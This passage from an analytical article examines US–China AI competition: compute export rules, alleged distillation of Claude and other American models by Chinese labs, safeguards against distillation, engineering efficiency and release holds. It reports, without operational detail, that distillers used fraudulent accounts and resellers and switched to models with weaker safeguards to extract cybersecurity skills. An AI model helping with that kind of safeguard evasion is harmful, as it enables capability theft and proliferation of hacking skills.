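"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 chips of about the same speed, or 2.7 times the threshold. The rule combines the processing performance of data centres that work as one, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a training run between linked sites, but it could still rent small, separate clusters to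 serve customers.

The rule could slow Chinese training far more than any release hold, but probably not before 2027. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and may grant some licences. Companies can also keep using models they have already trained.

### The accusations of copying

In the strict sense, distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities that a stronger teacher model gives to each possible next word. Developers that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities, so outsiders train on the text the teacher produces. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes this as a form of synthetic data. The most valuable text is the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which American developers now mostly hide or summarise.

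Distillation is common and often legitimate, since developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Americans object when outsiders do it secretly and against a developer's terms. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

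On 8 September, three American security agencies named six companies and said distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese developers' strategy, CyberScoop reports. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

That month Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers than in February. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

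| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic competes with these companies and lobbies for stricter controls on them, and outsiders cannot check its counts. But OpenAI has made similar complaints. On 30 September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

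China's commerce ministry has responded to claims that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3. The ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had done this, but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These statements are compatible only if Chinese developers distil models other than American ones, such as their own. The ministry later called the September claims "groundless and legally unsound".

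In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by then. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called such claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic's September report also accused SenseTime.

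### How much distillation adds

The number of exchanges is a better measure of how hard a company tried than of what it gained. Interconnects estimated in February that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, one training dataset for the American open model Olmo 3 had 20 billion. According to the post, the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but distillation was probably not a crucial factor, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

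The September figures weaken that conclusion. On the same assumption, Alibaba alone would have collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That estimate is probably too high, because not every exchange produces a training example. Most of Z.ai's exchanges, for instance, cleaned up material it had already collected. Still, Alibaba sent nearly three million requests a day at its peak, and a company would hardly do that for a negligible benefit.

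The Chinese companies also used Claude as a research assistant. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had it help build practice environments for reinforcement learning and study new model designs. SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. A company that gets this kind of help can progress faster without training its own model on Claude's answers.

Distillation cannot replace chips, though. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers cannot substitute for them. Interconnects points out that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power. An American model can grade the attempts, but the Chinese company must still run its own model millions of times.

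ByteDance would make a useful but limited comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned the distillation of competitors' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If developers that distilled had since moved far ahead of ByteDance, that would suggest distillation was decisive. But ByteDance is also much richer than a start-up such as Moonshot, so even a careful comparison could not separate the effect of the ban from that of money and chips.

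### When the newest model disappears

Companies that distill frontier models switch quickly to new ones. In its February post, Anthropic said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. While a new model is unavailable, these companies have to keep training on an older model's outputs. Those outputs are still very useful, but they don't capture whatever the new model does better.

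Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5. Gordon (2026) reports that Moonshot claimed K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5. On 22 July, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable for K3. If so, Moonshot had little time to do it, because Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 of those 37 days. The June order kept it off the market for the other 19, roughly half the time in which Moonshot could have copied it. K3 still came close to the best American models.

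Kratsios's claim may also be wrong. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed mainly at the Opus models, which stayed on sale throughout June. The only attempt to distill Fable it describes was by Z.ai. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm the charge either. If Moonshot distilled only Opus models, the hold on Fable had no direct effect on K3's training data.

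Z.ai's behaviour suggests that when one American developer is held back, distillers move to another, much as customers do. The company tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up because of the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, it then turned to Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Ruberry reports that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that the resulting model, GLM-5.3, rivalled Mythos at hacking. Holding back the most dangerous American model does little to keep such skills from China if a Chinese developer can learn them from the next most dangerous one.

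Strict access limits seem to work better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations. It may have missed some, but a distiller would need to get into an approved organisation rather than just open a false account, which is enough for an openly sold model. A limit based on nationality, like the June directive, is much weaker. Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, but distillers got in through resellers that used false identities and stolen payment cards.

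Developers can also protect a model while they sell it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports Anthropic's October claim that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.1% of requests. With a 90% cut, a company would need ten days to collect what it used to collect in one. If the claim is right and distillers don't find a way around the safeguards, improving them could reduce distillation more than taking a model off sale for three weeks, and Anthropic would lose very few sales.

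### Engineering that continues regardless

Much Chinese progress comes from using scarce chips well, and DeepSeek's V3 is the standard example. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory each number takes and lets the chip do about twice as many calculations a second. Rounding is coarser, so engineers have to keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision to stop small errors from building up. V3 also uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it takes much less computation to run than a model of the same size that uses them all.

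None of these methods needs a new American model, so engineers can keep improving them while an American release is on hold. Chinese developers have plenty of researchers for this work. A Carnegie Endowment analysis cited by EconoTimes found that 41% of its 2025 sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked in China and 34% in the United States. Interconnects also credits the Chinese laboratories with excellent reinforcement learning systems.

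Better engineering may not close the gap with America. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, and a method that doubles what each chip can do also doubles the output of an American developer with several times as many chips. Anthropic adds that researchers need computing power to discover such methods. A company that can run ten experiments a week will usually find good ideas faster than one that can run three. Interconnects considers it misleading to call Chinese laboratories substantially more efficient, but suspects that necessity has made them slightly more so.

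### Beijing's own limits on releases

Chinese developers also face restrictions on releases. Since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public an AI service that could influence opinion. The rules don't cover models that a company only develops or uses internally, so they can delay a launch without stopping training. Compliance takes some work. According to Anthropic's February account, DeepSeek used Claude partly to produce answers to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy the censors.

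In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed with AI companies whether to restrict foreigners' access to the country's best models. Li (2026) wrote that month in *AI's new gatekeepers* that governments increasingly wanted a say in when frontier models came out and who could use them. A Chinese restriction would make an American hold less useful to China, because foreign customers who lost access to Fable could not switch to the best Chinese model.

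Some Chinese developers already keep their best work closed. Anthropic observed this trend in May, and Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before it released the weights. Such a delay lets a developer earn money from a model before anyone can download it. But a Chinese model without public weights has little advantage over an American one for customers who want a model that nobody can switch off.

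### Money

Chinese developers' revenue is small by American standards. MiniMax's listing prospectus showed revenue of about $53 million for the first nine months of 2025, roughly what Anthropic earned every day in the first quarter of 2026. MiniMax has presumably grown a lot since then, but so has Anthropic. Low prices and free downloads attract users more easily than they generate revenue, and Anthropic notes that investors have begun to worry about how Chinese developers will make money.

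It is less clear that a lack of money holds them back. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories lack both the chips and the capital to compete. Interconnects describes an organisation that has more funding than it can spend on research computing, because it cannot get enough chips, and that sees American models as one of its few ways to get more computing. Both descriptions may be right, but for different companies. Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for research from their large online businesses, while Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax depend much more on investors. Holding back an American model can bring them some extra customers, but if chips are the main constraint, a few million dollars of additional revenue would do little to speed their progress.

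### Squeeze or staying power?

In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described developers under pressure as Washington restricted their access to chips and American companies blocked distillation. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have said they may fall further behind for lack of computing power, and an executive at a large cloud company called the effect of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge", according to Anthropic.

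But there is also good evidence that China has a durable AI industry. Its developers have good engineers, cheap energy and large numbers of users, and they have stayed within months of the American frontier through four years of chip controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling chips to these developers, calls their open models "excellent".

Chinese developers' past success is a weaker guide to their future progress than it seems, because they achieved it partly with rented American chips and American models' answers. Anthropic's safeguards and the November rule now threaten their access to both. It is too early to see the rule's effect. The gap between American and Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index widened between late October and early December, but the rule was less than three weeks old by then, and American developers had just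 released several strong models.

A shortage of chips will probably hold Chinese companies back at the frontier but do less harm to the wider industry. A company that cannot train the largest models can still sell cheap, capable ones to customers who don't need the best, and it can keep improving them with better engineering. The first large Chinese models trained after February 2027 will be a much better test of how much the shortage matters. If they fall well behind the frontier, the shortage is holding Chinese companies back, but if they stay within a few months of it, the companies have either found other chips or needed fewer than Washington thought.

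### What a short hold could change

By a rough calculation, a short hold has little effect on even the largest distiller. At its average rate, Alibaba would make about 31 million exchanges during a 19-day hold. If it would otherwise have moved half of them to the new model, as MiniMax did, the hold would affect about 16 million exchanges, equal to a tenth of what Alibaba collected from May to July. Alibaba would still get those answers, but from a slightly weaker model, and would keep everything it had already collected.

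The same hold does not change Chinese developers' chips, engineers or published research, and it has almost no effect on their finances. It can delay them in copying a model's new skill if no other American model on sale has that skill. It can also keep a new coding assistant away from Chinese engineers for a few weeks.

A hold of several months would matter more. Interconnects expected Claude's advantage for teaching agent skills to fade within months as other models caught up, so distillers need new models to keep learning much from distillation. If all American developers stopped releasing new models, Chinese companies would gradually run out of new material to copy and have to rely more on their own computing power, the input Washington restricts most.
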